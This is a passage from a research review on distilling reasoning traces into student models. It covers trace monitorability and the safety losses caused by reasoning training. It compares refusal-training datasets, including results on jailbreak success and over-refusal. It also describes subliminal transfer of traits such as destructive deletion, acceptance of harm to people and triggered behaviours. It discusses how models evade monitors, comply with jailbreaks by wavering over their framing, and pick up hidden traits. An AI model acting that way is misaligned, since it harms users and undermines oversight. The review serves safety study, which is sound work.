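The student experiments count against the strongest claim on each side. A trace's content matters when a task needs many written steps. Swapped traces taught students almost nothing about long arithmetic problems, and shuffling the steps removed most of the benefit for a pretrained student. Fu and colleagues cite a related finding that models have more trouble evading a monitor when they need the trace to complete the task. Monitoring should therefore work best on hard problems, where a model has to write down something relevant.

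However, a plausible trace does not reliably show how a student model reached its answer. Some student models have learned to cite irrelevant facts before giving correct answers. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) found that the reasoning steps of a student model in medicine became less reliable as its accuracy improved, and its expressions of doubt did not reflect this decline.

None of these experiments shows that being hard to read makes a trace teach better. R1 traces are mostly ordinary English, but readers struggle with their length and changes of direction. Developers can therefore train on long traces, give people summaries or diagrams, and have monitors read the full text in case a summary leaves out a warning sign. After every round of fine-tuning, they should also count how often the student writes a complete trace.

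The missing experiment would test whether the traces that teach best are also harder to check. Researchers would insert the same mistakes into long traces and their summaries, then give people and weak models a fixed time to find them. They would also train students on the traces and summaries without the inserted mistakes to see which teach better.

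## Which traces make a student safer, and which make it less safe?

Training on mathematics or code often makes a student more willing to help with harmful requests, even though the data contain nothing harmful. Short traces that identify the danger and immediately refuse can teach it to refuse again. Long traces from DeepSeek-R1 are much less effective, even when they end in a refusal, and one set of them made some students less safe. Safety training can also damage the student's reasoning, but usually less when the student writes or rewords the traces itself.

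### How researchers measure safety

The attack success rate is the percentage of harmful requests that get a harmful answer, usually as judged by another model. Many of the requests are jailbreaks, which hide the harmful part behind a role, a story or an argument. Over-refusal is the percentage of harmless requests that a model declines. A common test, XSTest, uses questions that only sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process.

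A study needs both rates, because a model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of 0% and is useless.

### What reasoning training does to safe behaviour

*Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compares ten reasoning models with five ordinary instruction-trained models of similar size, from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. It sorts the reasoning models by training route into SFT (three s1.1 models), reinforcement learning (DeepScaleR and two Qwen3 models) and distillation (four of DeepSeek's distilled students).

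| Average for each group | Ordinary models | SFT | Reinforcement learning | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity of continued text | 17.7 | 41.9 | 31.4 | 20.3 |
| The same, when told to avoid toxic text | 13.5 | 40.9 | 20.9 | 13.8 |
| Stereotyped responses (%) | 4.9 | 4.5 | 14.4 | 10.5 |
| Correct moral judgments (%) | 59.1 | 25.7 | 53.3 | 52.5 |
| Refusals to give a moral judgment (%) | 0.5 | 82.7 | 15.8 | 32.0 |

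The SFT group did worst overall. The distilled students were about as toxic as the ordinary models but gave twice as many stereotyped responses. They also leaked less private data. When the prompt contained people's personal details and three examples of declining to reveal them, the distilled students revealed details 5.1% of the time, compared with 22.4% for the ordinary models and 82.7% for the SFT group.

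Despite the groups' names, DeepSeek's distilled students were also trained with SFT. The two groups differ in their data and starting models. The s1.1 models trained on about 1,000 traces for hard problems, while DeepSeek's far larger dataset also covered everyday tasks such as writing and translation. Those tasks may have protected everyday behaviour, but this comparison cannot confirm it.

Some of the SFT group's failures may also come from the test format, which required the exact answer "wrong" or "not wrong" to the moral questions. In a different experiment, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that s1.1-7B declined none of the harmless XSTest questions (*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*). If a model refuses four out of five moral questions but no XSTest questions, the cause may be the required answer format more than the subject.

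Kini and colleagues propose treating large shifts in a model's probabilities, relative to those of its ordinary counterpart, as a warning sign. They measured these shifts as Kullback–Leibler divergence in models with 1.5 billion parameters. On questions about recent news, the divergence was 294 for the SFT model and 12 for the distilled model. On the toxicity prompts, however, it was 357 for the distilled model and 346 for the reinforcement learning model, although distilled students were much less toxic on average. The divergence also adds up over every token, so a long trace can produce a large value even when the final answer has hardly changed.

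### Lost refusals and refusals never learned

Kini and colleagues tested refusal of harmful requests only on distilled students. These models handled 20% of harmful requests safely, compared with 80% for the ordinary models.

The distilled students may never have learned to refuse, so this may not be a loss. DeepSeek made the 7- and 8-billion-parameter students from base models. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2026), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, note that DeepSeek-R1 itself had a safety training stage with 106,000 prompts, while DeepSeek documents no such stage for the students.

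The s1.1 models give clearer evidence of a loss of safety because they started from instruction-trained models that could already refuse harmful requests. Xie and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct responded safely 82.8% of the time on average across three safety tests, compared with 38.3% for s1.1-7B. On the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, the figure fell from 97% to 28%.

This effect does not require long traces. In *Can Native Safety Travel?* (Shang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a 1.7-billion-parameter model with ordinary safety training had an average attack success rate of 2.6%. The rate rose to 14.2% after one pass of training on the short worked solutions in GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems.

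### Refusals that depend on the first sentence

Yamaguchi and colleagues studied when four reasoning models decide whether to refuse. They collected 1,946 harmful or borderline requests, had each model write five traces per request, and sampled five answers after each trace. An automatic judge scored each answer from 0 for a refusal to 1 for full and convincing help. Answers to the same request varied much less when they followed the same trace, so the trace affects the decision.

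The team then picked the 32 requests for which the trace made the most difference. They cut each trace off after its first sentence, then after its second, and so on, and had the model write the rest ten times from each point. The first sentence often settled the outcome in DeepSeek's distilled Llama model, while in gpt-oss-20B the outcome became clear gradually.

The distilled Llama model's average score on a request for identity theft instructions was 0.98 when its trace opened with "I'm trying to figure out how someone might commit identity theft" and 0 when it opened with "someone is asking me how to commit identity theft". DeepSeek's distilled Qwen model scored 1.00 and 0.13 with the same two openings. Both models had the same teacher, so they may have learned the same associations from it.

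Yamaguchi and colleagues hypothesize that students who imitate traces may learn "the form of deliberation without its full function". But the two models they compare also differ in size, and OpenAI trained gpt-oss-20B specifically to reason about safety rules, so distillation may not explain the difference between them.

Mathematics traces may weaken refusals through their openings, though nobody has tested this. A mathematics trace naturally begins with the model taking on the task. In the identity theft example, an opening of that kind led to compliance, while one that described the request instead of taking it on led to refusal. Liu and colleagues also found that students copy their teachers most closely near the start of a trace. A student trained on thousands of mathematics traces may therefore begin its trace for a harmful request by taking on the task.

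### Traces designed to teach refusal

Several teams have built training data to restore refusals in reasoning models. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) surveys the main methods:

| Method | What the student learns from |
|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | A short fixed trace followed by a refusal |
| SafeChain | Long traces from DeepSeek-R1 |
| STAR-1 | 1,000 carefully filtered traces in which a larger model applies safety policies |
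| SafePath | A short safety reminder at the start of the trace, with no training on the rest |
| UnsafeChain | Corrected responses to prompts that had produced unsafe ones |
| ThinkSafe | Refusal traces that the student writes itself |

An obvious way to try to make a student safer is to train it on a strong reasoning model's safe responses. Zhang, Loye and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models*, tried this with DeepSeek-R1. They combined 200 harmful questions with 20 jailbreak templates, collected R1's responses and used a classifier to remove any with an unsafe trace or answer. They trained four students on 1,000 of the remaining responses and 100 responses to harmless questions.

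Each student was tested on 50 other harmful questions, asked in three ways: unchanged, rewritten to be persuasive, and revised repeatedly by an attacking model in response to the student's answers. The average attack success rate for DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter Qwen student fell from 63.3% to 38.0%. Qwen3-14B's rate barely improved, from 60.0% to 58.0%.

### Five risky patterns

Reading R1's traces, the team found five patterns that could explain the poor results:

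- **No awareness of the risk:** the model treats the harmful request as an ordinary task.
- **Wavering over the request:** it recognises the harm but debates whether to help anyway.
- **Wavering over the framing:** it rejects the harmful part but considers playing along with the role or story around it.
- **Harmful details:** while thinking, it writes down information that would help the attacker.
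- **Contradiction:** it decides to refuse in the trace and then complies in the answer.

The classifier removed many examples of the other patterns, but it missed the wavering over framing because nothing in those traces is directly harmful. The share of traces with this pattern rose from 33% to 66% after filtering.

To test whether this mattered, the team trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen student on three sets of 250 examples. With the filtered traces, the attack success rate was 45.0%. Removing every pattern except wavering over the framing brought no improvement. Removing the wavering too reduced the rate to 21.0%. This is good evidence that wavering over a jailbreak's harmless-looking parts can teach a student to comply with the whole request, though the team tested only one student.

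Filtering out all five patterns would leave only 6.6% of R1's responses, so the team instead changed the instructions to R1, telling it to refuse immediately and not to consider other ways of fulfilling the request.

### Short traces, templates and empty traces

The same team also tried much simpler traces from GPT-4o, which does not reason at length by default. Some were short and free-form, while others followed a template that checks the request against eight categories of harm, such as violence and privacy, and then states a conclusion. The last version left the trace empty and gave a fixed refusal.

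Each cell in the table gives the average attack success rate, followed by over-refusal on 150 harmless XSTest questions. The distilled students are DeepSeek's.

| Safety training | Distilled Qwen 7B | Distilled Llama 8B | Qwen3-14B | Distilled Qwen 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3 / 0.8 | 60.0 / 2.6 | 60.0 / 2.7 | 52.0 / 2.0 |
| R1, ordinary prompt | 38.0 / 2.7 | 36.0 / 1.3 | 58.0 / 2.7 | 31.3 / 0.7 |
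| R1, told to watch for risks | 14.7 / 5.3 | 10.7 / 5.3 | 13.3 / 6.7 | 7.3 / 4.7 |
| R1, told to refuse immediately | 6.7 / 6.7 | 6.0 / 5.3 | 6.7 / 10.7 | 3.3 / 7.3 |
| GPT-4o, short trace | 7.3 / 12.0 | 6.0 / 6.7 | 12.7 / 6.0 | 1.3 / 2.7 |
| GPT-4o, template | 4.0 / 10.7 | 7.3 / 6.0 | 2.7 / 14.7 | 2.7 / 6.0 |
| Empty trace | 63.3 / 10.0 | 34.7 / 2.0 | 1.3 / 4.0 | 26.7 / 3.3 |

Short traces and templates worked about as well as R1's improved traces. The GPT-4o data also come from a different model, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of length, but long reasoning was clearly unnecessary for these requests. Changing the teacher mattered less than changing the kind of trace. When Gemini-2.5-Pro replaced R1 as the teacher, the 7-billion-parameter student's rate was 30.0% with the ordinary prompt and 14.7% with the improved one.

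Leaving the trace empty was a poor choice. It made the smallest student no safer. It made Qwen3-14B very safe, but that model's LiveCodeBench score fell from 63.9% to 25.9%. The distilled 32-billion-parameter student's MATH500 score fell from 92.2% to 52.2%. The empty traces may have taught these students to skip their reasoning on other tasks, as happened in the trace collapse experiments by Twist and colleagues.

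The 100 harmless examples also mattered. Without them, attacks on the 7-billion-parameter student succeeded only 1.3% to 2.0% of the time, but it refused up to 54.7% of the harmless questions.

### The reasoning cost of safety training

Safety training can make a student worse at mathematics and science, an effect researchers call the safety tax. Xie and colleagues suspected that unfamiliar text was the cause. They used three existing safety datasets: DirectRefusal, STAR-1 and R1-ACT, whose traces explicitly assess whether a request is harmful. They first had the student reword every trace and answer. A program restored the original wording if the reworded version was too long or commented on the rewording task.

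They trained s1.1-7B on the original and reworded versions. "Reasoning" is the average score on four tests, including MATH500 and GPQA Diamond, and "safe" is the average percentage of safe responses on three safety tests.

| Dataset | Original: reasoning | Reworded: reasoning | Original: safe | Reworded: safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 57.8 | – | 38.3 | – |
| DirectRefusal | 18.5 | 48.7 | 99.5 | 96.3 |
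| STAR-1 | 40.7 | 44.1 | 98.4 | 98.1 |
| R1-ACT | 21.1 | 42.3 | 98.4 | 98.4 |

Rewording recovered 77% of the lost reasoning score with DirectRefusal and 58% with R1-ACT, but only 20% with STAR-1. In another test with 600 examples, reasoning accuracy rose from 29.0% when none were reworded to 66.4% when all were. Rewording also helped a 32-billion-parameter student, whose reasoning score fell from 68.4% to 47.0% with the original DirectRefusal data but only to 60.1% with the reworded version.

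The direction of the loss is more reliable than its size. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scores only 19.2% on MATH500 here, compared with 60.4% on GSM8K, so the grading program probably missed some correct answers or the 5,000-token output limit cut them off. A trained student may likewise lose points because its answers have become longer or harder to grade.

Zhang, Loye and colleagues saw a much smaller drop in reasoning scores. With R1's improved traces, the average on three reasoning tests rose by 0.5 points for one student and fell by 0.1 to 5.3 points for the others. The learning rate may explain much of the disagreement. Xie and colleagues used ten times the rate that gave Zhang, Loye and colleagues the best balance, and Zhang's team found that higher rates clearly damaged reasoning. Repeating Xie and colleagues' comparison at the lower rate would show how much rewording still helps.

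### Ten examples are enough to teach refusal

Xie and colleagues also trained the student on only ten examples from each dataset. Its average percentage of safe responses rose from 38.3% to between 88.4% and 98.2%. They conclude that safety training mostly activates knowledge the model already has. This fits Du and colleagues' result with 20 mathematics traces.

A student needs better data to learn to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Before safety training, s1.1-7B answered all of the harmless XSTest questions. After training on ten R1-ACT examples, all of them harmful requests, it answered 43.8%. With the full dataset of 959 examples, which also contains harmless requests labelled as harmless in their traces, it answered 81.2%. More data did not always help. With the full DirectRefusal set, the student answered 49.8%, about the same as with ten examples.

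### ThinkSafe and self-written refusals

Rewording still starts from another author's traces, but in *THINKSAFE* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) the student writes all the traces and responses itself. For each harmful prompt, the team tells the student that the prompt is harmful and instructs it to refuse. The student then writes a trace and a refusal, and a safety classifier removes any unsafe results. The student responds to harmless prompts as usual. Training leaves out the added instruction, so the student learns to refuse without it.

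A short formula explains why the student's own text should change it least. Let p be the student's distribution over responses to a prompt, and α the probability that one of those responses passes the safety filter. Let p⁺ be the student's distribution over only the responses that pass. For any distribution r of safe training responses,

KL(r ‖ p) = −log α + KL(r ‖ p⁺)

The first term is the divergence that the student can't avoid in becoming safe. If a quarter of its responses pass the filter, this term is −log 0.25, or about 1.39. The second term is zero only if the training responses follow the student's own distribution of safe responses. Training on another model's refusals usually makes the second term larger. ThinkSafe's added instruction also changes the distribution, so its second term isn't zero either. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that a smaller divergence doesn't guarantee better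 reasoning.

Each cell below gives a safety average, then the average on four reasoning tests. The safety average combines three rates of harmful responses with the over-refusal rate, so lower is better.

| Student | Before | SafeChain | STAR-1 | ThinkSafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 48.2 / 45.0 | 45.3 / 39.9 | 41.9 / 41.7 | 29.7 / 44.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 35.3 / 64.9 | 37.6 / 60.9 | 25.6 / 65.0 | 17.4 / 64.4 |
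| Qwen3-4B | 22.6 / 74.5 | 31.6 / 73.9 | 20.4 / 74.6 | 5.1 / 77.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 19.6 / 76.1 | 29.4 / 78.7 | 15.4 / 78.6 | 4.5 / 78.4 |
| Distilled Llama 8B | 39.1 / 67.7 | 33.7 / 64.1 | 13.6 / 64.5 | 19.1 / 67.6 |

ThinkSafe gave the best average safety score for every student here except the distilled Llama model. STAR-1 made that model safer than ThinkSafe did, but lowered its reasoning score by three points. The classifier Llama Guard 3 both filtered ThinkSafe's training data and judged the harmful responses in the tests, so some of ThinkSafe's improvement may be specific to that classifier.

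Training on SafeChain, whose long traces come from DeepSeek-R1, made three of the four Qwen3 students less safe on average. On StrongReject, a set of harmful requests, Qwen3-8B's rate of harmful responses rose from 4.5% to 39.0%. Wavering in R1's traces would explain this, but nobody seems to have counted the risky patterns in SafeChain.

### What the student's own traces contribute

Three further tests by Lee and colleagues help explain the results.

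The first experiment removed the reasoning from the refusals but left it in the responses to harmless prompts. The distilled Llama model's safety average worsened from 19.1% to 33.7%, and its reasoning score fell by about 3.5 points. Qwen3-0.6B became slightly safer without that reasoning but lost 2 points on the reasoning tests.

In the second, two students of similar size swapped data. Qwen3-1.7B's reasoning score fell by 22.6 points when it trained on traces from DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter distilled student. When the DeepSeek student trained on Qwen3-1.7B's traces, its safety average fell by 14.3 points, compared with 8.0 points with its own traces, but its reasoning got worse. A similar number of parameters therefore doesn't guarantee that one model's traces will suit another.

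In the third test, the team left out the instruction to refuse, sampled five responses per prompt, and kept a prompt only if all five were safe. Qwen3-8B did not improve, with a safety average of 21.3% compared with 19.6% before training. A prompt that the student handles safely half the time has only a 3% chance (0.5⁵) of passing this filter, so the filter removes the prompts the student could learn most from. Rejection sampling removes hard mathematics problems in the same way.

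ThinkSafe needs a student that can already recognise harm, so it may fail on a base model with no safety training. Short traces from a teacher clearly instructed to refuse are a better first choice for such a model. With either source of traces, developers should mix in harmless requests and keep the learning rate low.

### When distilled refusals backfire

Even refusals without traces can make a student less safe. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained three students on answers from OpenAI's o1-mini to about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages. It then tested them on 3,150 other prompts, some in languages that were not in the training data.

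The teacher gave an unsafe answer to 3.1% of the test prompts. The middle columns show each student's rate of unsafe answers, and the last column shows accuracy on GSM8K.

| Student | Before training | All answers | Simple refusals only | GSM8K: before / all / simple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 12.5 | 13.9 | 5.9 | 70.4 / 62.6 / 61.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B-IT | 5.0 | 21.6 | 12.0 | 60.6 / 53.0 / 55.3 |
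| Qwen3-8B | 5.7 | 8.3 | 4.0 | 92.1 / 87.5 / 87.7 |

All three students became more vulnerable after training on the full set. Repeated runs confirmed this for Gemma and Qwen, but Llama's small increase could be due to chance.

A model judge classed about a third of o1-mini's answers as borderline. These include careful discussions of controversial history and answers that work through an unsafe role-play. These answers are safe in themselves, but a student may learn from them to engage with such prompts without learning where to stop. When the team trained only on simple refusals, Llama and Qwen became safer than they were before training, but Gemma was still less safe. The loss in mathematics remained for all three.

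This looks much like the problem with R1's traces, because students learned to engage with the harmful prompt from responses that pass as safe. The resemblance is an inference, since one experiment altered traces and the other altered only answers.

### Can safety from pretraining carry over?

Refusals that developers add late in training are easy to lose, as the GSM8K result showed. Shang and colleagues tested whether a student could inherit more durable safety from SafeLM-1.7B, a teacher that learned safety during pretraining. Its developers had rewritten moderately unsafe web pages with safer wording and context, and turned the most unsafe pages into refusals and educational articles.

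The student was the version of SmolLM2-1.7B with standard pretraining. The team compared on-policy distillation with training on text that the teacher wrote. All models also received ordinary safety training. The team measured each model's average attack success rate on four tests before and after fine-tuning it on GSM8K.

| Model | Before GSM8K | After GSM8K | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
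| SafeLM | 0.2 | 0.8 | 27.4 |
| SmolLM2, ordinary safety training only | 2.6 | 14.2 | 48.0 |
| SmolLM2, text written by SafeLM | 0.3 | 15.5 | 46.5 |
| SmolLM2, own text scored by SafeLM | 0.2 | 5.2 | 48.2 |
| SmolLM2, own text, teacher without safety pretraining | 1.8 | 15.8 | 48.1 |

All five models look safe before the mathematics training. Staying safe afterwards required both the specially pretrained teacher and practice on the student's own text. The two versions taught by SafeLM also used different loss functions, so who wrote the text may not explain the whole difference between them.

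The benefit was smaller for larger students from another family. After fine-tuning on GSM8K, the rate for Llama-3-8B was 11.9% with on-policy distillation and 16.7% with ordinary safety training. The benefit disappeared when at least 20% of the later fine-tuning data was harmful, and the distilled SmolLM2 then did no better than the ordinarily trained one. The experiments used a single teacher and no reasoning traces, so it remains open whether this kind of safety would survive training on long traces.

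### Do the same traces help with reasoning and refusal?

Fit with the student matters for both reasoning and safety traces. Some teachers suit students much better than more capable teachers do, and students usually keep more of their reasoning ability when they write or reword the safety traces themselves. But familiar text is not enough in either case. STAR-1's traces were less familiar to Qwen3-1.7B than ThinkSafe's (perplexity 7.35 versus 1.55), yet they did not lower its reasoning score.

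Filtering traces by their final result has similar limits, because a correct answer can follow faulty mathematics and a refusal can follow a trace that teaches compliance. The consequences seem worse for safety. Students learned almost as much from ordinary wrong answers in mathematics as from right ones, whereas traces that seemed safe but had the wrong kind of hesitation left students vulnerable.

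Hesitation in traces may therefore help a student with mathematics but make it less safe when it should refuse a request. Removing failed approaches made most of Luo and colleagues' students worse at mathematics, while removing wavering made a student safer. This contrast is an inference from separate experiments, and hesitation differs between the two cases. In mathematics, it usually means abandoning a failed calculation. In the harmful traces, the model reaches the right decision and then reconsiders part of it.

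One possible reason, also untested, is that a mathematics problem gives the model something to check doubtful steps against. A jailbreak supplies arguments for complying, and more thinking gives the model more chances to adopt one. But learning to correct a bad start may still be useful. Xie and colleagues' reinforcement learning method, RECAP, starts the model's trace with misleading reasoning so that the model learns to recover. They report that RECAP improves refusals and reduces over-refusal.

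The success of short traces may not extend to harder decisions either. Most of these tests use plainly harmful requests, which take little thought to recognise. *Safety for Whom?* points out that existing methods target broad categories of harm, and studies how a model can learn to refuse only some requests within a topic. Longer reasoning could be more useful for these finer distinctions.

A direct test would train the same student separately on three sets of refusal traces of equal length. In the first set, the teacher would refuse immediately. In the second, it would begin to comply and then correct itself, and in the third, it would recognise the harm and then waver over the framing. Comparing attack success and over-refusal on obvious and borderline requests would show whether any hesitation is harmful, or only hesitation after the right decision.

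## Can a student pick up a teacher's unwanted traits from harmless-looking traces?

Yes, students have picked up favourite animals, a habit of deleting files and a greater willingness to risk harming people from text that mentions none of these things. The effect is most reliable when teacher and student start as the same model, but its size varies widely between models, traits and repeated training runs. Filtering out suspicious examples has not reliably prevented it.

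### Preferences hidden in numbers

A student can pick up a teacher's trait from text that seems unrelated to it, an effect researchers call subliminal learning. Cloud, Le and colleagues reported it in 2025 and published it in *Nature* in 2026. They used instructions or fine-tuning to give a language model a trait, such as a love of owls. They then had this teacher write number sequences, code or reasoning traces on unrelated subjects, and filtered out anything that hinted at the trait. When they trained a fresh copy of the original model on the remaining text, it acquired the trait too.

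The original experiments relied mainly on OpenAI models that developers can no longer fine-tune. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) tested the result on open models, training each student on 10,000 number sequences from a teacher. When the teacher was instructed to love Donald Trump, a Qwen2.5-7B student named Trump in about 78% of its answers, compared with about 0.06% for a control student trained on numbers from a model without those instructions.

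Other traits and models gave much weaker results. Qwen students whose teachers preferred elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals less often than the control did. Gemma-3-4B showed smaller effects than Qwen, and Ministral-8B showed almost none. Chess moves also passed on preferences, but less strongly than numbers.

The best figures for reasoning traces come from *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues, 2026). Teachers told to love an animal wrote traces for GSM8K problems, and the team removed traces that had wrong answers or mentioned the animal. The team then measured the probability that the first word of each student's reply to questions such as "What is your favorite animal?" would be that animal.

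Across five models, this probability rose by an average of 3.3 percentage points during training, while it fell by 0.2 points in the controls. Most of the increase came from Gemma-3-4B, which gained 13.3 points, while the other four models gained 0.8 on average. Results with number sequences also don't predict results with traces, since Qwen2.5-7B gained 9.1 points from number sequences and 0.3 from traces.

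### Why one step of imitation can be enough

Cloud and colleagues also proved that a small step of imitation moves a student toward a teacher that shares its starting point, whatever the text is about. Zhang and Chen (2026) give a simplified version of the argument in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*.

Let θ₀ be the shared starting parameters and θ₀ + d the teacher's parameters, where d is a small change. Let z(θ) be the list of a model's outputs on the training inputs. The Jacobian J, taken at θ₀, records how much each output changes when each parameter changes slightly. To a good approximation, the teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by

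z(θ₀ + d) − z(θ₀) = Jd

The student tries to reduce half the squared distance between its outputs and the teacher's. At θ₀, the gradient of that error is −JᵀJd, so one step with learning rate η changes the student's parameters by

s = η JᵀJd

The inner product of this step with the teacher's change is

d · s = η dᵀJᵀJd = η ‖Jd‖²

A squared length is never negative, so the step cannot point away from the teacher. The inner product is zero only if Jd = 0, meaning the teacher's change has no effect on the training outputs at this level of approximation. The calculation is the same whether or not those outputs are about owls.

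In an invented model with two parameters, u and v, the training output is u + 2v, so J = (1, 2). The teacher raises v by 0.1 and leaves u alone, which raises its output by 0.2. The student's step is then η(0.2, 0.4), which raises v as the teacher did but also raises u, because the output alone doesn't show which parameter changed.

Moving toward the teacher therefore does not guarantee that the trait grows. If v − 3u measures the trait, it rises by 0.1 in the teacher but changes by η(0.4 − 0.6), or −0.2η, in the student. The guarantee covers the trait if the teacher's change was a gradient step to strengthen it, because d then points in the direction that increases the trait fastest. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) derives a similar result for the student's outputs on the teacher's original task.

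### What the argument leaves open

The derivation doesn't apply when the teacher and student are different models. Without a shared starting point, parameters in the same position can have unrelated functions, and the two models may not even have the same number of parameters.

The theory also covers only the student's first training step. The Jacobian changes as the student learns, and *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) points out that the theory doesn't guarantee that later steps stay aligned with the trait. In Zhang and Chen's experiments with small image classifiers, larger changes to the teacher helped the student acquire a hidden skill, but very large changes made the student do worse.

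Even when the teacher and student share a starting point, the training outputs may contain little information about the trait. Zhang and Chen trained a teacher to confuse trousers with sandals, then trained a student to match its outputs on handwritten digits only. In a narrow, fully connected network, the student made the same error about 41% as often as its teacher. In convolutional networks, which process an image in small patches, the student picked up almost none of the error. The student could learn only the part of d that affected the digit outputs.

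### A shift inside the model

A language model's internal activity at each token is a long list of numbers. Researchers can change the model's behaviour by adding a fixed list, called a steering vector, to this activity. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) proposes that an instruction such as "You love cats" works much like a steering vector, and that the student learns a similar vector from the teacher's text.

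The teacher's vector is the average difference in the teacher's activity with and without the instruction. During training, the student's activity shifted in nearly the same direction, while the activity of students trained on ordinary numbers shifted little. Removing the vector from the teacher while it wrote the numbers prevented nearly all of the transfer. Undoing the shift in a trained student removed more than half of the trait.

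This helps explain why some preferences transfer and others don't. Across 16 animals, preferences tended to transfer best when their vectors most changed the original model's stated preference. Four vectors didn't change it, and none of those four preferences transferred. A vector taken from one model also helped predict that model's numbers much better than another model's, which fits the finding that number sequences fail to carry traits between models.

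Subliminal learning depends on how developers train the student. Blank and colleagues found it only with low-rank methods such as LoRA, not with full fine-tuning. It also required an optimiser of the kind most language model training uses, which scales each parameter's update separately. Several studies below also use LoRA, so their results may overstate the risk for developers who update every parameter.

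### Correct answers that change another model's choices

Traces in ordinary English can transfer a trait between model families. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) trained one copy of Qwen3-32B to accept risks of human harm in pursuit of its goals and another to avoid them. Both copies and the original model then answered science and mathematics questions with step-by-step reasoning. Tang and Yen kept only correct responses and used the same questions for all three datasets, which removes the usual objection that the teachers supplied different problems.

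The students then played an agent that had to choose between pursuing its objective and avoiding a stated risk to people. The table shows how often each student avoided the harm. The students in the last two rows learned by on-policy distillation.

| Student and training | Harm-accepting teacher | Original teacher | Harm-avoiding teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, teacher's text | 31.0 | 45.6 | 58.7 |
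| Granite-4.1-8B, teacher's text | 28.1 | 44.7 | 51.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, own text | 28.4 | 35.5 | 35.8 |
| Granite-4.1-8B, own text | 33.4 | 39.5 | 42.5 |

The gap between the two altered teachers was 23 to 28 points with teacher-written text and 7 to 9 points with on-policy distillation. Students can therefore acquire a teacher's disposition without training on anything the teacher wrote. The on-policy runs used a different set of questions, so the smaller gap doesn't show that this method is safer.

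The effect was less consistent when the teachers came from Mistral-Small-3.2-24B, and the Granite student's results differed little between these teachers. The students' responses to harmful requests showed no consistent pattern in any model family. A developer who checked only whether the students refused such requests could have missed the change in their decisions.

Traits may pass between model families through English text when they do not through numbers, because both models have learned what the words mean. But English text does not always carry a trait across. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to count letters and had it answer unrelated general instructions. After training on those answers, a student from the same starting model improved from 27.3% to 59.8% at counting letters. A student from another family did not improve, scoring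 9.8% before training and 9.5% after.

### Agents that learn to delete

A preference for destructive actions can also pass between agents. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (Dang, Xie and Younis, 2026) used a teacher that tended to delete files and accounts when it could have archived or suspended them. The teacher wrote short plans for safe tasks such as generating reports, and a filter discarded every plan that named a destructive tool or contained a word such as "remove" or "clear". A student trained on the remaining plans then planned responses to 100 ambiguous situations, such as an account that had broken the rules.

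The student chose a destructive action first in an average of 35.5% of trials across three training runs, compared with 1.2% before training. The individual runs scored 8.8%, 37.8% and 59.8%. The format of the plans explains part of the increase. The plans were much shorter than the original model's and went straight to an action, and a control student trained on equally short plans from a harmless teacher chose a destructive action first in 6.9% of trials.

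A second experiment let the agents look up information before acting, then executed their actions. The student's first action was destructive in 24.9% of trials, 20.0 points above the control. The student irreversibly destroyed something in 33.9% of episodes, compared with 11.2% for the control and 6.4% for the untrained model. This is better evidence of a transferred trait, because the control stayed close to the untrained model on first actions. In the single-turn tests, students nearly always obeyed explicit bans on destruction, so the danger is mainly in decisions the instructions leave open.

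### Broad traits and rare triggers

Some unwanted behaviour appears only when triggered. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) compared this with a broader trait. They trained some teachers on benchmark questions and others to refuse whenever a prompt contained certain words. The students learned either from the teachers' text or from the teachers' probabilities for each token.

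Benchmark knowledge passed from teacher to student through sampled text, including plain number sequences. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, Qwen3-0.6B scored 56.3% after training on numbers from a benchmark-trained teacher and 47.4% after training on numbers from an ordinary one. Gains on GPQA were smaller, averaging about six questions, and the Gemma students gained little or nothing on ARC-Challenge.

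The triggered refusals hardly transferred through text. When the trigger was present, the teachers refused 99% to 100% of the time, but their students refused only about 1% of the time on average. When students were instead trained to match the teachers' probabilities on ordinary English prompts, the average rose to 57.5%, and the highest rate was 85.5%. Dang and colleagues also found that students did not pick up a teacher's habit of deleting when triggered, though that teacher had learned the habit only weakly.

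A triggered behaviour barely changes what the teacher writes when the trigger is absent, and each sampled token gives very little information about a change that small. If a teacher's probability for some token rises from 30% to 31%, an observer would need roughly 8,000 samples to distinguish the two values at two standard errors, but would see the change immediately in the probabilities.

A trigger can pass to a student through sampled text if there is enough of it. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. Students trained on the teacher's probabilities for 90,000 number sequences answered in French 23.5% of the time when such a name appeared and never otherwise. A student trained on sampled text first responded to the trigger after about 3.4 million examples. Its rate peaked at 17.0% and ended at 8.5%. Mansurov and colleagues'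 result therefore supports a claim about ordinary amounts of sampled text, but it doesn't show that such text can never carry a trigger.

### Cheating learned from honest solutions

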